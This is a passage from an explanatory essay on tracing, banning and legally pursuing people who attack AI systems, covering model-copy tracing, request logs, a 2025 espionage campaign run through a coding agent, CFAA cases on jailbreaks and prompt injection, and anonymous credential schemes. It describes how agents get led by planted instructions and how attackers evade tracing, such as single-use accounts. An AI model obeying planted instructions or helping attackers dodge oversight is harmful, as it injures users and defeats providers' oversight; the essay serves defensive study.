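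Hu, Cheng and Dou used standard attacks that don't account for the mask. An attacker who knew about it could probe their own copy to find values that never affect the answer, then change those values too. The attack would still work, but the attacker's score would rise, and an innocent customer might then have the lowest score. Printing a sticker and filming it through a car's camera would also alter every value. The road-sign scenario motivates the research on both the mask and the tracer, but the experiments used digital files.

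### Customers who combine their copies

One person can buy several copies under different names, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Cheap accounts therefore weaken this kind of tracing too.

Fang and colleagues tested an attacker who had two copies of the model and made sure that the altered picture fooled both. The effects of the two copies' tracers partly cancel out, so the attack again exploits the main classifier that all customers share. Tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. They restored it to 97.5% by giving each of six customers a separate main classifier and training these classifiers to have different gradients. This is unlikely to work for thousands of customers. Zhang and colleagues note that the computation needed to train models jointly to differ grows with the square of the number of models, and the studies they cite had produced sets of two and six models.

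The random mask allows a different remedy when two customers each make an adversarial example on their own copy and then average the two pictures. Any value that both copies blank will still have changed very little. If each copy blanks a random half of the values, about a quarter of all the values are blank in both. Hu, Cheng and Dou score every possible pair of customers on the values that both copies blank and pick the pair with the lowest score.

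Ten customers form 45 possible pairs, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The method identified both colluders in 56% to 85% of cases, averaged over six ways of blending the pictures. Accuracy improved with several adversarial examples from the same pair and fell when a third customer colluded. The investigator also has to know how many customers colluded. With 10,000 customers, there are about 50 million pairs to score, or about 167 billion groups of three.

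A seller can also try to make collusion less rewarding. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that with the original secret patterns, each extra copy steadily raised the attackers' chance of fooling a victim. When they varied the strength of the patterns according to how confident the model was about a picture, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even when the attackers combined 40 copies. They could test a version of the Boundary Attack with only up to ten copies, and couldn't tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still slowly rising. They measured how well attacks spread, so their results don't show whether an investigator could trace the ones that succeeded.

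Attackers may also build adversarial examples using a model copy that someone else leaked. *CLMTracing* (2025) describes how to train each user's copy of a code-writing language model to give distinctive answers to secret prompts. If a leaked copy turns up, the provider can send it those prompts and learn whose it was. *BlackCATT* (2026) reports that ordinary watermarks can identify a single leaker but fail when several people combine their copies. This kind of trace leads to the customer whose copy leaked, who may have no connection to the attackers.

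### Finding the account in the logs

A provider that runs one model for everyone on its own servers can look up who sent a picture, provided it has kept the right records. For every request, a useful log contains:

- the input, or a compact description of it that allows comparison
- the time, which narrows the search
- the account, the particular key or login session, and the network address
- the exact model version and its answer, since an adversarial example may fool only the version that was running that day

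Storage is cheap if the provider keeps only compact descriptions of the pictures. Chen and colleagues' detector uses about 512 bytes per picture. For a photo site with a million uploads a day, a year of descriptions would fill 187 gigabytes and cost less than $5 a month to store at the price they used. Storing the pictures themselves, at perhaps 2 megabytes each, would cost nearly $19,000 a month.

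Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records early, because a log that can identify an attacker can also reveal what everyone else uploaded. One compromise is to keep suspicious requests much longer than ordinary ones. But a log made to catch attacks in progress may be useless for later investigations. Blacklight, for example, can delete its fingerprints every day, which would leave nothing to compare with a picture reported a month later.

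If the picture hasn't changed since the upload, an exact digital fingerprint will find it. Pictures found elsewhere have often been resized, recompressed or captured in a screenshot, so the investigator has to search for similar ones, and large searches produce false matches. Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day, and the comparison wrongly matches two unrelated pictures once in ten million tries. A search through a year of uploads would produce about 36 wrong matches. If the investigator knows the day of the upload, the expected number falls to 0.1. The investigator can rule out more matches by running the picture through the model version recorded for each one, since the version recorded for the right match should make the same mistake again.

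The account that uploaded a picture may not belong to the person who made it, because other people may download a picture that gets past the filter and post it again. If the attacker found the picture by testing versions on the site, their account will show a long series of nearly identical uploads before the successful one, while the account of someone who reposts it will show only one. Jailbreaks also spread this way. A prompt copied from a forum post may come from a thousand accounts, but the account with a series of failed drafts probably belongs to the prompt's author. An author who spread the drafts over many accounts is harder to find.

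### From an account to a person

A log entry shows which credential sent a request. If 40 developers at a company share an API key, the provider can identify the company and perhaps an office network, but only the company's own records can show which developer was responsible. Resellers deliberately create a similar problem. An attack through the reseller Poison Claude would lead to one of its pooled accounts, and only Poison Claude might know which customer sent the request.

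A log can also show signs of a stolen credential. A sudden change in the account's network address, hours of use or type of request suggests that someone else has taken it over, which can help clear the owner. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an owner who carried out the attack could change all three to fake a theft. Physical security keys make stolen passwords less useful, but malware on the owner's computer may still be able to send requests once the owner has logged in.

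AI agents also make tracing harder because they act with their users' credentials. Suppose the assistant searching for an apartment reads a planted instruction and sends a harmful request. The log will show that request under the user's account, just as if the user had asked for it. To tell the difference, the provider needs a record of what the agent read before each action. Giving each agent its own credential, linked to the user who started it, would at least show that a program sent the request. If the agent runs on another company's service, the model's provider may see only that company's key.

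Uncertainty grows with each link. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure of having found the right upload, 90% sure that nobody had stolen the key, and 70% sure which employee was using it. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \approx 60\%.$$

That may justify suspending the key while the company investigates, but it is weak grounds for accusing the employee.

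### The 2025 espionage campaign

Evidence becomes much stronger when a provider can link many sessions, as in one case Anthropic investigated. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Its threat intelligence team investigated and found that the activity was part of a large hacking operation.

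According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into doing 80–90% of the work of breaking into networks, from scouting targets to collecting data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

A single session of this kind can look innocent, because companies pay security firms to scan their networks for weaknesses, and those firms use AI agents too. But if later sessions exploit a weakness in the same network and then sort through the company's files, the sequence looks like data theft in progress. The range of targets adds to the evidence. A large security firm might work for 30 such organisations at once, but it could show its contracts with them.

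The attackers' reliance on automation probably helped the investigators, because the agent carried out most of the operation through Anthropic's service, where the company could record it. A hacker who asks a chatbot for a few pieces of code and does the rest by hand leaves a much smaller record.

Anthropic could act on the accounts without knowing who was behind them. It banned them, warned affected organisations, and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also added classifiers to detect similar abuse.

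Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which identifies a sponsor but no individual. Account logs alone could hardly establish state sponsorship, so investigators usually need other evidence, such as equipment or methods that match earlier operations. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution because the logs behind it are private.

The company tracks this group under the label GTG-1002. Such a label is useful even if nobody learns the members' names, because investigators can link new accounts to it when the group returns after a ban. A catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer lists 37 of these labels for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

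### Attacks without a useful account record

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no sessions to link together. This table shows what a provider's log contains when the attacker does the important work elsewhere.

| What the attacker does | What the log contains | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an open-weight model offline | Nothing | Nowhere |
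| Builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and uploads it once | The finished input | The account that uploaded it |
| Plants a prompt injection on a web page | The user's request and the planted text | The user, who is a victim |

Marked copies don't help with open-weight models, because everyone downloads the same file. To give each person a different version, the developer would have to control every download, and people could still share their copies.

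A transfer attack leaves one log entry, which can be enough to find the account on a site that requires a login. But the upload looks ordinary, and by the time someone notices the picture, the provider may have deleted the record. The log also contains no failed attempts that would show intent. The account holder can say that they found the picture online and did not know it was unusual, and this may be true.

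The most useful evidence for tracing a prompt injection is the planted text, provided the log also records which page it came from. The landlord who hid instructions in an apartment listing probably has an account with the listings site, so the investigator needs that site's help. Even then, the site's records may show only a disposable email address.

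## Bans, lawsuits and deterrence

Tracing an attacker deters others only if they expect something unpleasant to follow. The economics of crime offers a simple model, in which an attack is worthwhile if

$$G > C + pS.$$

$G$ is the gain from the attack, $C$ is the cost of carrying it out, $p$ is the chance of being identified and punished, and $S$ is the penalty, expressed in money.

### A spammer, a criminal and a state-backed team

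The amounts in this table are invented, but they show how identity checks affect different attackers. The last two columns give $C + pS$.

| Attacker | Gain | Email login only | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual spammer | $20 | $1 + 50% × $0.10 = $1.05 | $1 + 50% × $100 = $51 |
| Paid criminal | $5,000 | $30 + 1% × $50,000 = $530 | $1,500 + 2% × $50,000 = $2,500 |
| State-backed team | $1,000,000 | $10,000 + 20% × $1,000 = $10,200 | $50,000 + 50% × $1,000 = $50,500 |

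The photo site catches the spammer half the time, whether it uses email logins or verifies identities. With an email login, the spammer can replace a banned account for ten cents. If the site verifies identities and allows one account per person, a ban means losing the site for good, which this spammer values at $100. The spammer then gives up because authentication has raised the penalty.

The criminal buys accounts that other people have verified, so the checks mainly raise the cost of the attack. They also raise the chance of punishment a little, because more people could inform on the criminal. The attack is still profitable. If investigators could raise the chance of punishment from 2% to 10%, the total expected cost would be $6,500 and the criminal would do better to stop.

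Identity checks more than double the chance of identifying the state-backed team. This hardly matters, because the team works in a country that won't prosecute it, and its only penalty is the nuisance of replacing some accounts.

### Certainty and severity

Doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty, but real offenders don't seem to respond this way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from a review of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment (Nagin, in *Deterrence*).

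Some of the studies he relies on compare people who face different penalties. In California, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, a modest effect for such a large threat. In Florida, penalties rise sharply at 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. By contrast, the threat of a short but nearly certain jail term worked well on people who hadn't paid their fines.

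One reason may be that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). Nagin also points to the informal consequences of an arrest, such as the disapproval of family and friends, which don't depend much on the sentence.

This suggests that a provider should try to catch more attackers instead of threatening them with worse penalties. The advice suits the spammer, who has a verified name and lives within reach of a court. It works poorly for anonymous attackers, because nobody they know finds out about the ban. Nagin notes that certainty deters only if the consequence is distasteful, and losing a ten-cent account isn't, even if it is certain. A provider may also learn a foreign attacker's name and still be unable to get them arrested.

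Police also deter crime by being visible. Visibility is harder for a provider, because attackers who can see when they are detected can learn to avoid detection, as they did with Blacklight. But a provider could publish how many attackers it catches without revealing how it detects them.

None of this work measures whether the threat of identification makes people give up adversarial attacks. The criminological studies above concern ordinary offenders and unpaid fines. Chen and colleagues counted the accounts that an attack uses up. Fang and colleagues' paper on tracing has "deterrence" in its title, but they measured how often they found the right model copy. A direct test would introduce identity checks for a random half of new users and compare the number of attacks from each half. It would also have to determine whether attackers had stopped or moved to another provider.

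### Is fooling a classifier hacking?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, or CFAA. It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending code or commands. Prosecutors can bring charges under the act, and victims can sue.

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) suggested that evasion attacks might fall under the second part. Their example is someone who alters a cheque so that a bank's image-recognition system reads a higher amount. Prosecutors could argue that the altered image is code and that the bank's financial loss is damage.

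Two years later, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues concluded in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that evasion attacks probably don't violate either part. Under the act, damage means harm to the integrity or availability of a system or its data. An attacker who fools a classifier makes it give a wrong answer but doesn't delete or corrupt anything. The attacker also hasn't broken in, because any user may send queries.

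At the time, some courts held that users exceeded their authorisation if they broke a site's terms of service. Siva Kumar and colleagues applied this reading to terms based on Google's. Those terms banned reverse engineering and scraping but not misleading the model, though a photo site could have written a stricter clause.

The Supreme Court mostly ruled out that argument in 2021. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it held that a police officer who looked up information in a police database in order to sell it hadn't exceeded his authorisation, because he was allowed to use the database. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who uploads a disguised violent picture from their own account has gone through an open gate, so the CFAA probably doesn't apply.

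Jailbreaks are harder to classify. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar ask whether the model behind the prompt box counts as a separate area. If it does, a user who extracts private training data has obtained information from an area closed to them. Otherwise, the user is more like a thief who talks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. They consider a violation plausible but not certain.

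Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues more confidently that a model's content restrictions are a barrier made of code, and that bypassing them resembles the database attack in which typed text runs as a command. He acknowledges the objection that the law may protect only real barriers and not "speed bumps". This objection seems strong for jailbreaks, since a trained refusal may depend on how the user words the request. His comparison also fits stealing private data better than it fits getting the model to write a new answer that the provider would have preferred it not to give.

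In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a narrow view of access in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant shopped on Amazon from its users' accounts. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court defined access as "entering a computer system itself" and held that the users had done this, not Perplexity. The ruling was preliminary and didn't concern jailbreaks, but a definition based on entering seems to favour the view that merely persuading a model isn't hacking.

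This law is even harder to apply to the landlord who plants instructions in an apartment listing, because the assistant reads the listing with its user's permission and the landlord never enters any computer system. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* calls this a gap in the law, because the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access.

### Fraud, contracts and stolen logins

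Other laws fit some evasion attacks better. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), US wire-fraud charges could probably apply to many attacks that cause financial losses, even where the CFAA doesn't. Such charges would cover the altered cheque, but probably not a violent picture posted to shock people.

A provider can also sue a user for breaking its terms of service, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule out such claims. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and the landlord may never have accepted the terms of the company that runs the assistant. The provider also has to know whom to sue, and an email address may not reveal that.

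A court may not need a hacking law to punish an attacker whose name is already known. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe a man who represented himself in a Connecticut lawsuit and hid white text on a white background in his filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The judge, reading on paper, noticed the odd gaps and found the instructions. In August 2026, the judge sanctioned him under the court's rules on good faith, apparently the first such decision in the US.

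Authentication can also strengthen a case under the CFAA, because a login is the kind of gate that the Supreme Court described. Someone who uses a stolen key has no permission to use the model, whatever they ask it.

A ban may have a similar effect. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 ruling that Power Ventures' continued use of Facebook was unauthorised after Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. A banned attacker who returns under a new account might therefore break the law even if the original attack didn't. However, Power Ventures was a company that had received a formal letter, and a provider would have to show that the new account belongs to the person it banned.

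### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys

In July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' stolen API keys to generate prohibited content with its Azure OpenAI service. It sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court that December. The complaint, quoted in Security Affairs' *Microsoft took legal action against crooks*, accuses them of using the stolen credentials and custom software to "break into" Microsoft's computers. Microsoft therefore didn't have to argue that bypassing a model's safeguards is hacking in itself.

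According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members of the group wrote tools to get around the safeguards, and others adapted and supplied them, often with different levels of service and payment. Customers used the tools to make images, including sexual pictures of celebrities. The group had collected the keys from public sources where their owners had left them exposed.

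The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but didn't name them, to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries.

The lawsuit alarmed the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft says this reaction shows a "powerful deterrent impact". The reaction shows that people who had felt anonymous came to fear exposure, which fits Nagin's findings. But frightened people may only become more careful, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many stopped or how much key theft fell.

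Account records alone would have pointed to the owners of the stolen keys, so Microsoft needed other evidence to identify the attackers. The first court filing helped it gather more information about the group, and quarrels among the members led to tips. Few providers have the resources to investigate every attack this way.

### OpenAI's bans of October 2026

A ban is much cheaper than a lawsuit. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of accounts it traced to Russia and Iran. The operators had used ChatGPT for influence campaigns, not evasion attacks, but a provider would ban accounts for either.

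The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which helped expose them, according to a researcher quoted in WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports weren't fully reliable, because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

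The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, so the operators had been placing articles for more than a year before the announcement.

OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them. It thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company for hire but couldn't identify the company. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI gave information about both operations to the authorities. Unless someone identifies the operator, the only certain penalty is the loss of some accounts, though publicity may also drive away clients who pay for secrecy.

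### Banned users who come back

Some banned users return. OpenAI banned a Russian operation called Stop News in 2024 and again in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the operators were posting on websites that posed as the same news outlets as before. They had also begun using other companies' AI tools to make videos, which OpenAI couldn't prevent.

A French government agency found that they used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports about them. The publicity may have made them more cautious, but they mostly switched from images to text and video.

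Other attackers plan for bans. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used each ChatGPT account once to improve its malware, then abandoned the account. Banning an account after that has no effect on the group.

An operation can also continue without the model. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that it linked to a pro-Russia campaign (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The institute the campaign promoted kept its website online and continued to post, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

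These cases show that bans sometimes fail, but not how often. Providers see the people who return and get caught again, but they can't easily tell those who gave up from those who came back unnoticed.

### Security researchers

Legal threats may deter honest researchers most, because they publish attacks under their own names, while a criminal with a stolen key can ignore the same threats. Suppose a paper is worth $2,000 to a researcher, and there is a 3% chance that the company sues and causes $100,000 in legal costs. The expected cost is $3,000, so the researcher drops the project.

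In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that a ban in the terms of service won't deter serious attackers but may lead researchers to stop testing or reporting flaws. They called such terms a legal form of "security theater". They also argued that companies would have more reason to build technical defences if they couldn't rely on their terms.

The threat is real. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, describes the Act's use to punish beneficial security research. Albert and colleagues point to an online archive of legal threats made against researchers over decades. They also note that OpenAI, responding to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

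In 2022, the US Justice Department told its lawyers not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. But companies can still sue, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state laws, as a specialist told Insurance Journal (2022). The department could also reverse its policy at any time.

In March 2024, 23 AI experts proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. It would protect them from legal action and from losing their accounts. More than 350 other researchers and experts signed a letter in support. Protecting accounts matters because a provider can stop a study by banning the researcher, without going to court. Providers also sometimes ban ordinary users by mistake.

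Deciding who qualifies is hard, since an attacker can also claim to be doing research. A provider could require researchers to register, use only their own accounts and report what they find before publishing it. Verified identities would make this easier, and OpenAI already gives vetted security researchers extra help. But a provider that chooses its own testers can leave out its critics, and some researchers may need to test a system without announcing themselves. An independent body could vet researchers instead.

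A company's promise not to sue also doesn't bind prosecutors, so Albert and colleagues want Congress to limit researchers' liability. Kilovaty would keep jailbreaks within the CFAA but have prosecutors pursue only the harmful and dangerous ones, such as those that produce working malware. That would spare most researchers, but someone testing whether a model will write malware may have to get it to write some, and could still be prosecuted.

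## Limiting and tracing use without knowing every user's name

A provider has to link one party's requests to detect a search for adversarial examples. To sanction that party, it needs a name, or at least an identifier the person can't easily replace. A verified account meets both needs, but it ties every user's requests to a name all the time, including those of a customer who asks a chatbot about an illness.

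Since the 1980s, cryptographers have designed schemes in which users prove that they may use a service without revealing who they are. Most of these schemes also hide attackers. Cloudflare, whose network shields websites from attacks, says in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that no system for accessing the web can be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once. It adds that no widely used system makes the same people both anonymous and accountable.

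### Blind signatures

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. The cryptographer David Chaum found a way to sign a message without seeing it. Green (2026), in *Anonymous credentials*, compares the result to a club's wristband. The doorman looks at your ID and gives you a plain wristband, and the bartender then serves you without learning your name.

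To illustrate the method with tiny numbers, suppose a provider's public key consists of 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. After each calculation, we keep only the remainder from dividing by 33.

1. The user picks a random serial number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2.
2. The user computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the provider.
3. The provider checks that the user is entitled to a token. It then signs the 7 by raising it to the power of its private key: 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28.
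4. The user divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14, which is the provider's signature on 5.
5. Later, the user shows the pair (5, 14). Anyone can check it with the public key, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5.

With serial number $m$, blinding number $r$, public key $(n, e)$ and private key $d$, the provider computes

$$(m\,r^{e})^{d} = m^{d}\,r \pmod n,$$

because raising to the powers $e$ and $d$ in turn brings back the original number. Dividing by $r$ leaves $m^d$, an ordinary signature on $m$.

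The provider can't connect the pair (5, 14) with the request it signed. It saw a 7, but every usable serial number gives a 7 with some blinding number. For example, the serial number 13 gives a 7 with the blinding number 4.

Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, so real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) also specifies how to encode the serial number before the user blinds it. Without this encoding, someone could multiply two signed serial numbers to get a third with a valid signature.

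### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass turns such signatures into tokens for websites. On the photo site, users might log in with a separate company, the issuer, which checks their phone number and signs as many as 100 tokens an hour for each of them. Each upload uses one token. The site checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used the serial number before. The site's operators learn only that the issuer vouched for the uploader.

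This is by far the most widely used scheme of its kind. Cloudflare has accepted the tokens since 2019 and handles billions a day. Apple, Google and Microsoft also use the scheme, mostly to spare people the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Rate limiting with anonymous tokens does little against evasion attacks. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries in Chen and colleagues' tests. At 100 tokens an hour, an attacker would finish in about six days, and the site couldn't tell whether the uploads came from one person or many. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that a site can reject a suspicious request but can't cancel the tokens that the same person still holds.

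Timing can also weaken the anonymity. If someone spends a token a second after getting it, the issuer and the site may be able to match the two events by comparing timestamps. Users can avoid this by collecting tokens in advance, unless the site requires fresh ones.

### One credential with a fixed number of uses

Fetching a new token for every request is wasteful. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, designed a credential that a user can show at most $n$ times in each period, after which it refreshes automatically. In the version that Green describes, the credential contains a secret key $K$ that the issuer signed without seeing. For use number $i$ on a given day, the user computes a serial number

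$$SN = F(K,\ \text{date},\ i),$$

where $F$ scrambles its inputs so that the results look random. The user also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that $K$ belongs to a signed credential and that $i$ is within the daily limit. With a limit of 100, a 101st use would repeat a serial number, and the site would refuse it.

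Refusal is enough for a single site. If many services accept the same credential and compare their lists only at night, someone could spend each use several times during the day. Some schemes therefore add a penalty that reveals the cheat's secret key. Each request includes a point on a straight line,

$$y = k + a\,x,$$

where $k$ is the user's secret key, $x$ depends on the message, and $a$ is different for each permitted use. One point doesn't determine a line, so an honest user gives nothing away. But let $k$ be 7 and $a$ be 3, and let the user spend one permitted use on two messages with $x = 2$ and $x = 5$. The points are (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and so the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

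In a rate-limiting nullifier, users pay a deposit when they register, and PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* explains that anyone who recovers a user's key can take that deposit. The key leads to a name only if the issuer recorded who registered it. However, because the serial numbers depend on the key, anyone who has it can also identify the user's earlier requests. This is harsh on someone whose software sent a request twice by mistake. Camenisch and colleagues offer a gentler version that detects every reuse but keeps users anonymous if they do it only occasionally.

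An attacker who stays within the limit never pays this penalty, whatever their requests contain.

### Anonymous payment for language models

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose to use such credentials to pay for language models. The user puts a deposit $D$ into a contract on a blockchain and attaches a numbered ticket to each request, starting from zero. Every request can cost up to $C$, and the provider refunds whatever it doesn't use. For ticket $i$, the user proves in zero knowledge that

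$$(i+1)\,C \le D + R,$$

where $R$ is the total of their refunds so far. With a deposit of $10 and a maximum of $0.50 per request, a user starts with 20 tickets. If those 20 requests really cost $0.10 each, the refunds come to $8 and pay for 16 more tickets. The provider gets its money without learning who paid or which requests came from the same person.

A second deposit covers violations such as jailbreak attempts. The provider can have this deposit destroyed but can't keep it, so it gains nothing from false accusations. If the provider had $200 destroyed for each violation, an attacker would lose as much as if accounts cost $200 each, and no honest user would have to show a passport.

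The provider reports the offending ticket to the contract, which then destroys the right user's deposit. But the ticket is supposed to hide whose deposit that is, and Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the contract finds it. Users could perhaps be required to prove, before each new request or withdrawal, that none of their earlier tickets is on a list of violations.

In the replies, an engineer who had worked at the AI company Hugging Face warned that a provider can often use the length and timing of anonymous requests to link those from the same user. The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, which would add roughly 20–40% to the cost. Others objected that people will eventually reveal who they are in their prompts under any payment system. This is likely for someone who pastes in their own emails, but the payment scheme would still make it harder to connect a question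 about a local restaurant with one about overthrowing a government.

### Personhood credentials

A deposit large enough to deter a criminal may also be more than a student can afford. Personhood credentials instead limit access per person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, which shows online services that its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

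The hard part is making sure nobody gets two credentials. World, a private company, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Idena, another project, had people take tests at the same time, but some participants rented out their keys.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person shows the wallet to one issuer and receives a limited number of blind-signed tokens. Websites see only the tokens, so they don't handle identity documents that could leak. For now, the limit per person depends on wallets that stop people from registering with the issuer twice under different pseudonyms.

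Porcelli's ideal version replaces the tokens with a different pseudonym for each site, which one could compute as $F(K, \text{site})$. The photo site would receive the same pseudonym whenever a person came back, while other sites would receive unrelated ones. The photo site could keep a history for each pseudonym and ban it without learning the person's name. Porcelli says this version can't be deployed yet.

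Limiting each person to one credential weakens an assumption behind Sun and colleagues' theorem, that attackers have as many unlinkable identities as they want, but it doesn't stop people from renting out their credentials. Porcelli's design also lets people delegate their access to a program, so automated use wouldn't be evidence of renting.

### Bans and balances without names

A site can ban an attacker without knowing their identity. In a method that Green describes, the site sends each visitor a new random number $b$. The visitor uses their key $K$ to compute an answer, $F(K, b)$, and sends it with a proof that it is correct. If the visitor then attacks the site, the site puts $b$ and the answer on a public list. From then on, all visitors must prove that their own key would have given a different answer to every $b$ on the list, which the attacker can't do. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*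 (2026), a draft internet standard, doesn't support lists of banned users, on the grounds that controls which need an abuser's identity can't work with anonymous logins, but Green's method doesn't need the identity.

The time needed to check each visitor grows with the number of bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. With a list that long, every visitor would wait 19 minutes even if each proof took only a tenth of a millisecond.

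Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) give each user a hidden balance instead. After every request, the server deducts some credit and issues a new credential for the rest, without learning how much is left. Cloudflare suggests deducting more for suspicious requests, so that a series of them uses up the balance even if no single request justifies a ban.

This suits the photo site well. Say each user gets 1,000 credits a month, an ordinary upload uses one, and a violent picture that the filter catches uses 50. An honest user can post 1,000 pictures, but an attacker runs out after 20 failures. Of the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, the one with the fewest flagged queries had 244, so it would use up 13 people's monthly credits. An honest user whose picture was wrongly flagged would lose 50 credits instead of their account.

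An empty balance, unlike a permanent ban, stops an attacker only until the issuer hands out new credit. The issuer can't withhold that credit from the attacker, because it doesn't know whose balance ran out.

### Group signatures

Unlike these methods, group signatures can give the police an attacker's name. Each member of a group has a private signing key, and anyone can check a signature against a single public key for the whole group. The check shows that some member signed, but not which one. Every signature also contains the signer's identity, encrypted so that only a designated authority can read it, and a proof that the encrypted identity is genuine.

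If uploads to the photo site carried group signatures, the site would normally see only that a registered person had sent each picture. If someone later found a disguised violent picture, the site could ask the authority to reveal who had signed that upload. All other uploads, including the signer's other uploads, would stay anonymous unless the authority opened them too.

An authority that can identify attackers can also identify any other user, so it needs strict limits. The provider shouldn't be the authority, and it should have to show an independent judge evidence of an attack before a user is identified. The authority should have to prove that it decrypted the identity correctly, because otherwise it could frame someone. It should publish how many identities it reveals and tell the users it identified once an investigation ends. Using a new decryption key each month and destroying old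 ones after, say, a year would protect the anonymity of uploads that nobody had questioned by then.

Splitting the key also helps. Suppose five organisations each hold a share and any three together can reveal a user's name. If each has an independent 5% chance of misusing its share or losing it to a hacker, the chance that at least three do is about 0.12%. But the chances aren't independent if one government can give orders to all five.

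Whether such a power is justified depends on the service. Bellovin (2026), in *Anonymous age verification*, mentions a legal proposal for a "deanonymization agent" and calls it an unwanted feature for age checks. A site that only needs to know whether a visitor is an adult has no reason to identify that visitor later. A company that sells access to a model capable of breaking into networks has a better case for being able to trace its users.

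### The schemes compared

In this table, "one each" means that the answer holds only if nobody can get a second account or credential.

| Scheme | Does the service see one user's requests together? | Can it ban a person for good? | Can it name an attacker? | Who must be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified account | Yes | Yes (one each) | Yes | The provider and its ID checker |
| Privacy Pass | No | No | No | The issuer, to limit tokens and not compare times with the service |
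| Fixed number of uses | No | No | No | The issuer, to limit credentials |
| Fixed uses with a penalty | Only after overuse | Only after overuse (one each) | Only after overuse, if the issuer recorded names | The issuer, to limit credentials |
| Credit balance (ACT) | No | No, only until new credit arrives | No | The issuer, to limit credit |
| Ban list | No | Yes (one each) | No | The issuer, to limit credentials |
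| One pseudonym per site | Yes, on that site | Yes (one each) | No | The issuer, to limit credentials |
| Group signature | No | With the authority's help | Through the authority | The authority |

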